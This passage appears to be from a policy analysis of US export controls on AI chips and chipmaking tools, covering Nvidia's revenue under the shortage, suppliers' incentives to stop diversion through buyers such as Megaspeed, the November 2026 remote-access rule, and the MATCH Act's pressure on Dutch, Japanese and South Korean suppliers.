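In the formula, K is then $741 billion and P + X is $847 billion. If the rule shuts out $62 billion of demand, permitted buyers still want $785 billion, which is more than Nvidia can make, so L is zero. Jefferies' figure could be about right as an estimate of X, but it would be a loss of revenue only if permitted buyers wanted less than Nvidia could make. Jefferies and Nvidia therefore differ on whether P is at least K.

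UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri estimated that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk, according to the German investors' article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*. Ten percent of the revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 would be $74 billion, less than the $106 billion queue.

Jefferies' range may also overestimate X. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These countries have 7% to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to DBS figures in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. If they bought the same share of Nvidia's data-centre products, they would spend roughly $48 billion to $62 billion in fiscal 2028. That is close to Jefferies' range, but it includes purchases by American companies, which are exempt. But these countries may be buying a larger share of AI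 chips than their share of existing capacity.

Another check starts from what Chinese companies rent now. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rented clusters suitable for training their most advanced models are equivalent to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 has about the same computing power as an H200, so at the H200's price of $27,000, this stock of chips would cost about $32 billion. Nvidia could lose $44 billion in one year from Chinese tenants alone only if it had expected the stock to more than double.

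The evidence since the rule came out mostly supports Nvidia. The day after BIS issued it, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, which adds about $21 billion. On 1 December, Kress said cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*.

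Rental prices also suggest that other buyers want the capacity. Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, as data centres in Asia tried to resell capacity to American buyers. These figures come from the start-up Liquid Compute, cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The price had already been falling in October, so the rule does not explain all of the 7% drop. Even after the drop, the price was 58% higher than a year earlier. If nobody else had wanted the capacity, it should have fallen much further.

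There are reasons to be less confident about the queue. The 100% figure dates from before the rule, and Kress did not update it when Arcuri asked. She also said Nvidia was still assessing the effects of the controls, not that there would be none. Some of the $106 billion may come from customers asking for more than they need, as may have happened with the RTX cards.

Nvidia could also earn less from selling the same number of chips. It plans to raise prices in fiscal 2028 because its costs have gone up, but with fewer bidders it might not be able to raise them as much. If prices were 1% lower, its revenue would be about $7 billion below forecast.

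### What could end the shortage

Permitted demand would not have to fall far before the refused customers mattered again. The table uses Nvidia's forecast supply of $741 billion and assumes that refused demand stays at $62 billion. The figures are rounded.

| Fall in permitted demand | Permitted demand | Revenue without the refusal | Revenue with the refusal | Lost to the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
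| None | $785 billion | $741 billion | $741 billion | Nothing |
| 5% | $746 billion | $741 billion | $741 billion | Nothing |
| 10% | $707 billion | $741 billion | $707 billion | $35 billion |
| 20% | $628 billion | $690 billion | $628 billion | $62 billion |

The loss begins after a fall of about 6% and reaches its maximum after about 14%. A forecast of AI spending can easily be wrong by that much.

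Kress said she had seen no evidence that spending would peak in 2027 or 2028. She pointed to more than $2.5 trillion in cloud agreements that large cloud companies and others have to fulfil over the next several years, according to MarketBeat. These contracts are better evidence than a survey of intentions, but some of the companies that signed them will have to raise a lot of money to honour them. Buyers also need power and space for the chips, which Kress said were largely in line with plans for 2027 but only partly for 2028.

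New factory capacity could end the shortage even if spending keeps growing. In the example with 100 chips, the supplier lost no sales because permitted buyers wanted 110. If it expanded to 130 chips and demand stayed the same, it would lose all 20 of the sales it could have made to the refused buyers.

Nvidia is trying hard to expand. Its commitments to buy parts and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of long-term memory contracts. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists nearly $3 billion of agreements with the packaging company Amkor, and a plan for Kinsus to increase its production capacity for Nvidia's chip substrates to more than 3.5 times the present level.

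These commitments would make a slump more expensive. Nvidia has to take $203 billion of supplies in fiscal 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. It expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year, so the goods it sells would cost it $200 billion to $208 billion. It has therefore already promised to buy roughly everything it needs to meet its forecast. If sales fell 10% short of that forecast, it could be left with about $20 billion of parts, unless it could delay deliveries or use the parts later. Kress said the risk was limited because demand is strong and Nvidia will keep needing the components.

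Financing is probably the weakest point. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter. The other $47.5 billion in sales came from a group that includes industrial companies and smaller AI cloud providers, or neoclouds, which often borrow to buy chips. Sales to this group nearly tripled in a year. Kress said that higher capital costs had led neoclouds to reassess their plans. The bond yield of CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, rose to 15.7%, according to a Jefferies report described in Business Today's *US China chip war escalates*.

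Nvidia supports some of these customers financially. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Jefferies puts the total at $164.5 billion, which also includes Nvidia's promises to take cloud capacity. Kress told investors that some guarantees would end if a project was delayed or failed to find more financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*. That would limit what Nvidia has to pay, but it would still lose the chip sales to that project.

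### Lobbying in a slump

While demand exceeds supply, a licence to sell Blackwell chips to China would mostly let Nvidia replace one buyer with another. In a slump, the licence would bring in sales Nvidia could not otherwise make. Nvidia would also gain more from each chip if it had already committed to buying the parts. A chip that sells for $100 and costs $27 to make normally earns $73, but if Nvidia owes the $27 either way, selling the chip leaves it $100 better off.

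Despite the shortage, Nvidia increased its lobbying spending in 2025 and again in 2026, when it said it could not meet demand. It had H200s to sell, and it may have cared more about its position in China in five years than about the next quarter. A slump in demand would therefore add to the existing pressure to relax the restrictions.

Weaker demand elsewhere would also make Nvidia's case more convincing. A company that has told investors a rule will not affect its revenue would struggle to convince Congress that the rule is ruining it. After a few quarters of falling sales and write-downs, Nvidia would have losses to point to, and officials worried about jobs and share prices would be more willing to listen.

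Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants would feel a slump first, and some are already in trouble. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that operators in South-East Asia are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Operators can look for American customers for now, but there would be fewer in a slump. Many are based in Singapore or Malaysia, so they would complain to those governments, which did not write the rule.

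The chip companies with the least popular products would probably be next. Customers who cannot get Nvidia's newest systems may buy older ones or AMD's instead, but they would stop once they could get the newest systems without waiting. Memory makers with long-term contracts would have more protection, because Nvidia has promised to buy from them.

A slowdown in chip demand would reach equipment makers later, because they have orders to work through, but their sales could fall more sharply than chipmakers'. A chipmaker with 100 machines might replace five a year and buy another 20 to expand. If demand for its chips merely stops growing, its yearly orders drop from 25 machines to five.

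Between 2023 and 2024, ASML's system sales outside China fell from about €15.5 billion to €12.9 billion, but higher sales to China kept its total almost unchanged. If governments had banned most of its sales to China in 2024, ASML would have had few other customers for the machines.

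## What do suppliers gain or lose by preventing diversion?

Some of the demand that replaced Nvidia's lost sales in China also came from China. Diversion can happen through resale, front companies or data centres in third countries. The supplier collects the full price even if the buyer diverts the chips, and the harm falls on the countries that wanted to withhold them.

A buyer who plans to divert chips can also look like a very good customer. In October 2026, H200s sold in mainland China for far more than Nvidia's usual price, so a smuggler could pay the supplier in full and still make a large profit.

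### When careful checking pays

A supplier with doubtful orders can fill them without asking questions, or it can check the buyers and turn them away. If it cares only about money, it will check when

D × K × (F + R) > M + C

D is the chance that someone diverts the chips and the authorities find out. K is the chance that they can then hold the supplier responsible. F is the fine, R is the future profit the supplier loses through a damaged reputation, M is its profit on the doubtful orders, and C is the cost of the checks.

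Suppose a supplier has $100 million of doubtful orders and would make $70 million on them, and checks cost $2 million. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a sale, so F is $200 million. Let R be $100 million, D 25% and K 20%. The supplier then has a 5% chance of losing $300 million, an expected loss of $15 million. Checking would cost it $72 million in lost profit and expenses, so it fills the orders without checking. It would start checking only if the chance of that loss rose to 24%. All these numbers except the limit on fines are invented, but the profit on AI chips is large compared with the cost of checking a buyer.

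The result changes if other customers are waiting. A supplier that can sell the same chips to someone else at the same price gives up no profit by refusing a doubtful buyer, so M is zero. It then compares $2 million of checks with an expected loss of $15 million, and the checks are easily worth the money. Nvidia could therefore refuse doubtful buyers of its newest chips in late 2026 without losing profit, because it could not make enough of them to meet demand. In a slump, refusing those buyers would reduce its sales.

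### How many chips do smugglers divert?

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so estimates are very rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known one in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. They estimated from indirect evidence, such as reported cases, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $27,000 each, the median number of chips would be worth $3.8 billion, or about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that covers most of 2024. The low end would be worth $270 million.

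Prosecutions suggest that the low end is too low, at least for later years. The US Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors", according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The charges may overstate the amounts, but some smuggling presumably goes undetected.

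Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting it than by smuggling chips. The rented clusters that ChinaTalk counted would cost about $32 billion to buy, but they accumulated over several years, so that figure isn't directly comparable with one year's smuggling. Renting also appeared to be legal until November 2026.

### Who pays when chips are diverted?

In the largest recent case, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, in March 2026. They are accused of helping to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China through South-East Asia and Taiwan, and one is a Supermicro co-founder, according to Soha's *Megaspeed, Singapore nói rõ về các vụ việc liên quan Alice Huang* (2026), a Vietnamese report. In another case, the authorities arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips. He faces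 up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

Both cases target individuals, while the company that designed the chips keeps its revenue. Most of the big corporate penalties have been for companies' own sales. Cadence, a design software company, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million over sales of about $45 million to a Chinese military university. Seagate, which makes disk drives, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of drives without a licence.

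Cadence paid penalties of about three times the value of its prohibited sales, which would deter almost any company. Seagate paid 27% of the value of its prohibited sales, a serious penalty for a disk-drive maker. But a company with Nvidia's gross margin of about 73% would still profit after paying a penalty at that rate, even if it were certain to be caught.

The two departments also said that Commerce's monetary penalties had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a chip supplier whose customer resells.

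### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, quickly bought a large number of Nvidia chips. It emerged from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 (Khaleej Times, *What is Megaspeed?*, 2026). Bloomberg's review of trade records found that it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and it rented much of this to Alibaba (NextShark, *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*).

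The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export control violations. That September, an American official visited its data centre in Malaysia, where some Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. Officials suspected that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere and that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. This account is from the New York Times, as relayed by an Arabic report, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which adds that officials passed their concerns to Nvidia. Nvidia said there was no evidence that anyone had smuggled its chips to China.

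In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The timing fits the calculation above, since a request for records raises the chance that officials will hold the supplier responsible, but Nvidia may have had other reasons. The New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

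Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into whether companies including Megaspeed had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police concluded they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed any offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from the country. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

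US officials also suspect that Alice Huang is the intelligence asset in the scandal around Jensen Huang, but Beijing rejects this. The suspicion is separate from the question of where the chips went.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed by the time of the listing, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

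So far there are two open investigations and no finding that Megaspeed diverted anything. Even so, the case shows how hard it is to detect diversion. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its police needed records from abroad to establish where the servers went. They complained that Supermicro's cooperation had been limited and that repeated requests for American help had produced little. According to Soha, Supermicro says it has always answered Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

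Nvidia, by contrast, could have learned a lot cheaply. Even a $10 million investigation would have cost only about 0.2% of what Megaspeed spent.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS addressed both smuggling and renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to send BIS a monthly report on these sales. The report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review (2026).

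Suppliers also need a licence if they know that a data centre in any foreign country gives, or will give, companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, would exceed the limit. At $27,000 each, 758 H200s cost about $20 million. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, and it exempts computing used only to recommend products or content.

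The duty can continue after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. Data centres that were doing this before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

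This presumption makes ignorance less useful to suppliers. "Knowledge" in the US rules already included awareness of a high probability, but officials had to show that the supplier had that awareness, and a supplier that asked few questions left them little evidence. Now a missing answer is evidence against the supplier. If the presumption raised K from 20% to 80% in the example above, the expected loss would rise from $15 million to $60 million. That is still less than the $72 million cost of checking, but a slightly larger fine would make checking the less expensive option.

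The licence requirement for the five countries is simpler, because a supplier that needs a licence and ships without one has broken the rule, whatever it knew about the buyer. But a supplier that applies honestly and gets its licence has passed much of the responsibility to BIS, whose officials have to judge the buyer.

### Which remedies change the calculation?

Each remedy mostly changes one number in the formula. The table uses the same invented figures as above, so checking pays only if the expected loss is more than $72 million.

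| Remedy | Chance of discovery (D) | Chance of being held responsible (K) | Loss if held responsible (F + R) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 20% | $300 million | $15 million |
| Double the fine | 25% | 20% | $500 million | $25 million |
| Location checks | 60% | 20% | $300 million | $36 million |
| Presumption of knowledge | 25% | 80% | $300 million | $60 million |
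| Liability for resellers' conduct | 25% | 100% | $300 million | $75 million |
| Presumption and double fine | 25% | 80% | $500 million | $100 million |
| Presumption and location checks | 60% | 80% | $300 million | $144 million |

The remedies work much better together because the formula multiplies their effects. Location checks alone add $21 million to the expected loss, but they add $84 million once the presumption is in place.

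Higher penalties are the easiest remedy to announce, but they are also the weakest while the chance of punishment is low. If that chance is 5%, the fine would have to reach $1.34 billion, more than 13 times the value of the sale, before checking for diversion made financial sense for the supplier.

A government could instead make suppliers liable for diversion by their resellers, whether or not they knew about it. The reseller may be a front company with no assets to pay a fine, whereas a large chip designer can pay one and can choose its resellers. The supplier would have a reason to demand audits and the right to cancel contracts. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, already recommends that data centres do this. But the supplier might also stop selling to small companies, including honest ones, in places it considers risky.

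Location checks built into chips would mainly help detect diversion. In one design, a trusted server sends a request to the chip, which replies using a secret key that only it has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that passes this test from a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may just be busy. If a chip stops replying, officials have a reason to inspect.

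The Chip Security Act's proposed tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia passes every location test while a Chinese company trains a model on it.

Reports from data centres can fill that gap, since operators know who their tenants are or can find out. But operators have the same incentive problem as chip suppliers, because they earn rent from tenants while others bear the harm. The November rule requires operators to give their customer checks to suppliers, who must be able to show them to BIS, so false reports could go unnoticed unless BIS also inspects. If operators reported directly to BIS, officials could at least compare one operator's tenants with another's.

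### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers object that checks are expensive, especially now that they have to examine their customers' customers. This is a fair complaint from a small distributor. If a proper investigation of a data centre costs $200,000, that is 1% of a $20 million order but 20% of a $1 million one. The complaint is much less convincing from Nvidia, which could also investigate a data centre once and share the result with its distributors.

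A better objection is that companies can't comply with rules that keep changing. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. It now says a 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has authority over all of this, because BIS supported a bill, which has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access. Punishing companies for following official advice would be unfair and might teach them that careful compliance doesn't protect them. BIS therefore has reason to drop its claim about past deals, but it needn't stop asking who rents the chips from now on.

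Nvidia argued in August 2025 that backdoors or remote off switches in chips would give hackers a way in. This is a strong argument against an off switch, because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. A location check is less dangerous because it only reports where a chip is, although any added feature can contain flaws.

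Suppliers also fear that location tracking would make customers trust them less. The fear is reasonable, because Beijing used American proposals for such features to question the safety of the H20. Customers in other countries might also dislike a chip that reports its position to Washington, though Huawei has few chips to spare for any who want to switch. Nvidia plans to require smaller cloud companies abroad to run its tracking software, which suggests that it expects most of them to accept some monitoring. Customers might trust a location check more if independent researchers could examine the design and several countries ran the servers.

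### How diversion hides the cost of denial

A supplier loses less from a ban if some of the banned customers still get its products through intermediaries. If smuggling had continued at 140,000 chips a year after the H20 ban, Nvidia would have earned about $5.9 billion from those chips by late October 2026. That would reduce the middle estimate of its forgone revenue from about $47 billion to $41 billion. The real reduction is probably smaller, because in a shortage other customers would have bought many of those chips.

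Chinese companies rent so much computing power that renting has presumably made up for more of the sales lost to the ban than smuggling has. Nvidia's accounts don't count most of the resulting sales as Chinese revenue, so they make the ban look more effective and more expensive than it was.

A coalition that judges suppliers' opposition by their complaints under a leaky ban may underestimate how they would react to a tight one. Suppose a ban would cost a supplier $10 billion a year if nobody evaded it, but $4 billion comes back through intermediaries. The supplier lobbies over a $6 billion loss, and the country under the ban still gets many of the chips it wants. If the coalition then stops the diversion and no other customers buy the chips, the supplier's loss rises by two-thirds just as the ban begins to hurt its target.

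## How can allied countries share the cost of refusing sales?

A tighter ban would increase suppliers' losses, and some coalition members would lose more than others. The table shows what the five main supplier countries could refuse to sell and how much their leading firms depend on Chinese customers.

| Country | What it supplies | Leading firms' revenue from China | What it would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
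| United States | AI chips, design software, chipmaking equipment, some HBM | Nvidia about 7%, Applied Materials above 19% | AI chips, equipment and servicing |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | ASML 19% | EUV and immersion DUV machines, and servicing |
| Japan | Deposition and etching equipment, some lithography machines | Tokyo Electron above 19% | Advanced equipment and servicing |
| South Korea | HBM and ordinary memory | SK Hynix roughly a quarter in 2024 | HBM |
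| Taiwan | Fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC 11% in 2024 | Making advanced chips that Chinese firms design |

The 19% figure for ASML covers the first nine months of 2026. It comes from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which reports that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more.

These shares overstate what South Korea and Taiwan would lose, because most of what SK Hynix and TSMC sell in China is ordinary memory and other chips that a coalition would still allow. The Netherlands is very exposed for the size of its economy. ASML's sales of roughly €9 billion a year in China equal about 0.8% of Dutch GDP, whereas the $25.0 billion that Nvidia earned there in its best year was less than 0.1% of American GDP.

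### Backfilling

Backfilling happens when a supplier in one country takes the sales that another country told its own suppliers to refuse. Suppose two countries each have one toolmaker, and each toolmaker makes $10 million a year from the same Chinese customer. Keeping the tools from that customer would be worth $12 million to each country. But either toolmaker could fill the whole order alone, so the customer goes without only if both refuse.

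| | B refuses | B sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refuses** | A gains $12 million, B gains $12 million | A gains nothing, B gains $20 million |
| **A sells** | A gains $20 million, B gains nothing | A gains $10 million, B gains $10 million |

If B refuses, A gains $12 million by refusing too, but $20 million by selling. If B sells, A gains nothing by refusing and $10 million by selling. A is better off selling whatever B does, and so is B. Both therefore sell and gain $10 million each, although each would have gained $12 million if both had refused. The temptation to sell mostly disappears in a shortage, when other customers are waiting.

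Backfilling is hard to measure. An investigation led by Representative John Moolenaar found that five American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, cites these figures as a reason for tougher action against backfilling. But the total includes sales by American companies, and Lam and Applied Materials also sold more to China in those years. The increase mostly reflects a Chinese buying spree. To prove backfilling, the investigators would need to show that Dutch and Japanese companies won orders that American rules had stopped American companies from filling.

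### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

During Trump's first term, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China. The US government had to persuade the Dutch to do this, because the machine contained too little American technology for US rules to block the sale. According to Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment before the export licence lapsed.

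In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers, then asked Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Both agreed in principle late that year, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*. Japan's licence requirement took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch one in September. The Dutch rules did not name China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said they served national security and would affect a "very limited" number of companies and models.

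The two governments were not entirely free to refuse, because their toolmakers depend on American parts. When the Dutch rules came out, Washington was already planning to restrict shipments of foreign machines to about six Chinese plants if the machines contained even a small share of American parts.

The Dutch have since extended their controls, partly to keep the licensing in their own hands. In September 2024 they took over licensing from Washington for two older ASML immersion models. In January 2025 they announced licence requirements for more equipment, including some measuring and inspection tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. These changes brought Dutch policy closer to American policy, but ASML now applied to The Hague for the licences.

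The largest remaining difference between American and allied controls is servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Dutch also restrict only some models of immersion lithography machines.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close these gaps with or without allied countries' agreement. Its two main texts are the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

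Both bills would have US officials ask allies for two controls. The first is a countrywide ban on selling China equipment it cannot yet make in comparable quality and volume, including immersion lithography machines. The Senate text sets the volume threshold at 75% of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets. The second is a much broader ban on supplying certain Chinese plants, including those of the chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would cover servicing as well as sales.

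The Senate text gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and officials could extend that by up to 90 days. The House text gives them 240 days and a possible 60 more. If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's companies. It could do so through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components in their machines. Any American content would be enough. A company that ignored the rules could face fines or lose access to American technology. If an ally adopted the controls and officials later found that it had weakened them, the American ones would return within 60 days of that finding.

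The sponsors' case rests partly on fairness. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals, and that China gets around the present controls through front companies. The complaint is reasonable, particularly about servicing, because Lam's engineers have to stay out of plants where Tokyo Electron's engineers still work, and those plants keep running.

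The sponsors also want rules that a president cannot easily drop. That would make the refusal more credible, although the House version would expire after five years. Amuse on X objects that a fixed deadline strengthens the threat but weakens Washington's ability to bargain. If the Dutch offered to immediately stop servicing the most capable machines in return for continued sales to older plants, the president might prefer that to a wider ban, but the law might not let him accept. The newsletter also reports that the Dutch trade minister would ask the administration not to enforce the act. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than it must, so the law may bind future presidents less than it appears to.

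In early December 2026 the act still depended on Congress passing the defence bill. Press reports differed on whether allies would have 150 days or about eight months. Eastland reported that, in a late concession, companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright. How much this concession matters depends on how BIS reviews the applications, because a licence requirement with a presumption of denial would be close to a ban.

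### The Dutch objections

Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. ANP's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* reports that his government wants Congress to separate it from the defence bill, because the government sees no chance that Congress will reject the defence bill. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing.

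The Dutch government's main argument is about sovereignty. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do" and said Europe was considering countermeasures, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. The Dutch prefer to judge licences case by case. On 4 December, Sjoerdsma rejected the compromise on servicing, according to the German stock report *ASML Aktie* (2026).

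The Dutch government's argument about sovereignty fits its actions, although a government defending its largest company has an obvious reason to talk about sovereignty instead of money. The Dutch accepted restrictions when they wrote the rules and issued the licences themselves, and they rejected a compromise that would have saved ASML some revenue but left the decision to Washington. If the argument is sincere, a coalition would have to offer the Dutch a say in the rules as well as compensation to win them over.

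ASML's Roger Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Servicing and upgrades in China brought in only about €1.3 billion in 2024, less than 5% of revenue, so his estimate probably also includes lost sales of new machines that customers would not buy if ASML could not maintain them. JPMorgan estimates that the US MATCH Act could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%.

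ASML also argues that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to figures from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times. An industry veteran quoted there expects that, if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese lithography company could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

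The argument is stronger for other toolmakers than for ASML. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, so Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials might lose customers for good. Chinese lithography is much further behind. Chinese companies also gained their market share while ASML could still sell many machines in China, so continued access does not prevent substitution.

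Whether a servicing ban would work is uncertain. Some experts think the machines would be unusable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this because many of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are Chinese and could work for the plants instead. Spare parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. A ban on new machines would take longer to have an effect, since CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

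### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea has a different problem, because its chipmakers buy restricted equipment for their own plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. The American rules of October 2022 would have cut these plants off from that equipment, so the US government gave both companies a one-year authorisation. In 2023 it made the authorisation open-ended by naming the plants "validated end-users". Plants with this status can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

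In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to expand or upgrade. It then granted annual licences for 2026, so Samsung and SK Hynix can keep their plants running but need Washington's approval again each year. This gives Seoul a strong reason to avoid a quarrel over export controls, although a company that fears losing its licence may become less willing to depend on American equipment.

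Both versions of the MATCH Act exempt existing plants in China from the countrywide ban if foreign companies still own and run them. New plants would not qualify. The exemption removes much of the cost to South Korea and lets ASML keep selling machines to the exempt plants.

South Korea's government has been reluctant to tell its companies what to sell. In 2023, when China was considering restrictions on Micron's memory chips, the Financial Times reported that the US government had asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from replacing any sales Micron lost. After China imposed the restrictions, a South Korean vice-minister said the companies would decide for themselves. Although the buyer had rejected the American supplier in this case, the supplier's competitors had the same incentive to take its sales as in the toolmaker example.

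### Ways to share the loss

| Method | Who pays | How to verify a loss | How someone could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rules | Each supplier bears its own loss | Not needed | A government drafts rules that spare its own companies |
| Pressure through the foreign direct product rule | Suppliers in countries that did not agree | Not needed | The strongest member moves costs onto the others |
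| Direct compensation | Taxpayers in the supplier's country | Audit cancelled orders and write-downs | The supplier exaggerates demand |
| Purchase guarantees | Taxpayers in the countries that promise to buy | Count unsold goods | The supplier unloads obsolete products |
| Preferential access to members' markets | Customers and competing suppliers in those markets | Not needed | Members protect favoured industries in the name of security |
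| Common fund | All members, by a formula | Joint audits | Members inflate their claims |

The same export ban can cost some allied countries more than others. A ban on immersion lithography machines applies to every country, but only the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Nikon make them, so American companies lose nothing directly. The House bill originally also had a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which America's Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron make, but an amendment dropped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but a Dutch official could fairly ask why the lithography ban stayed.

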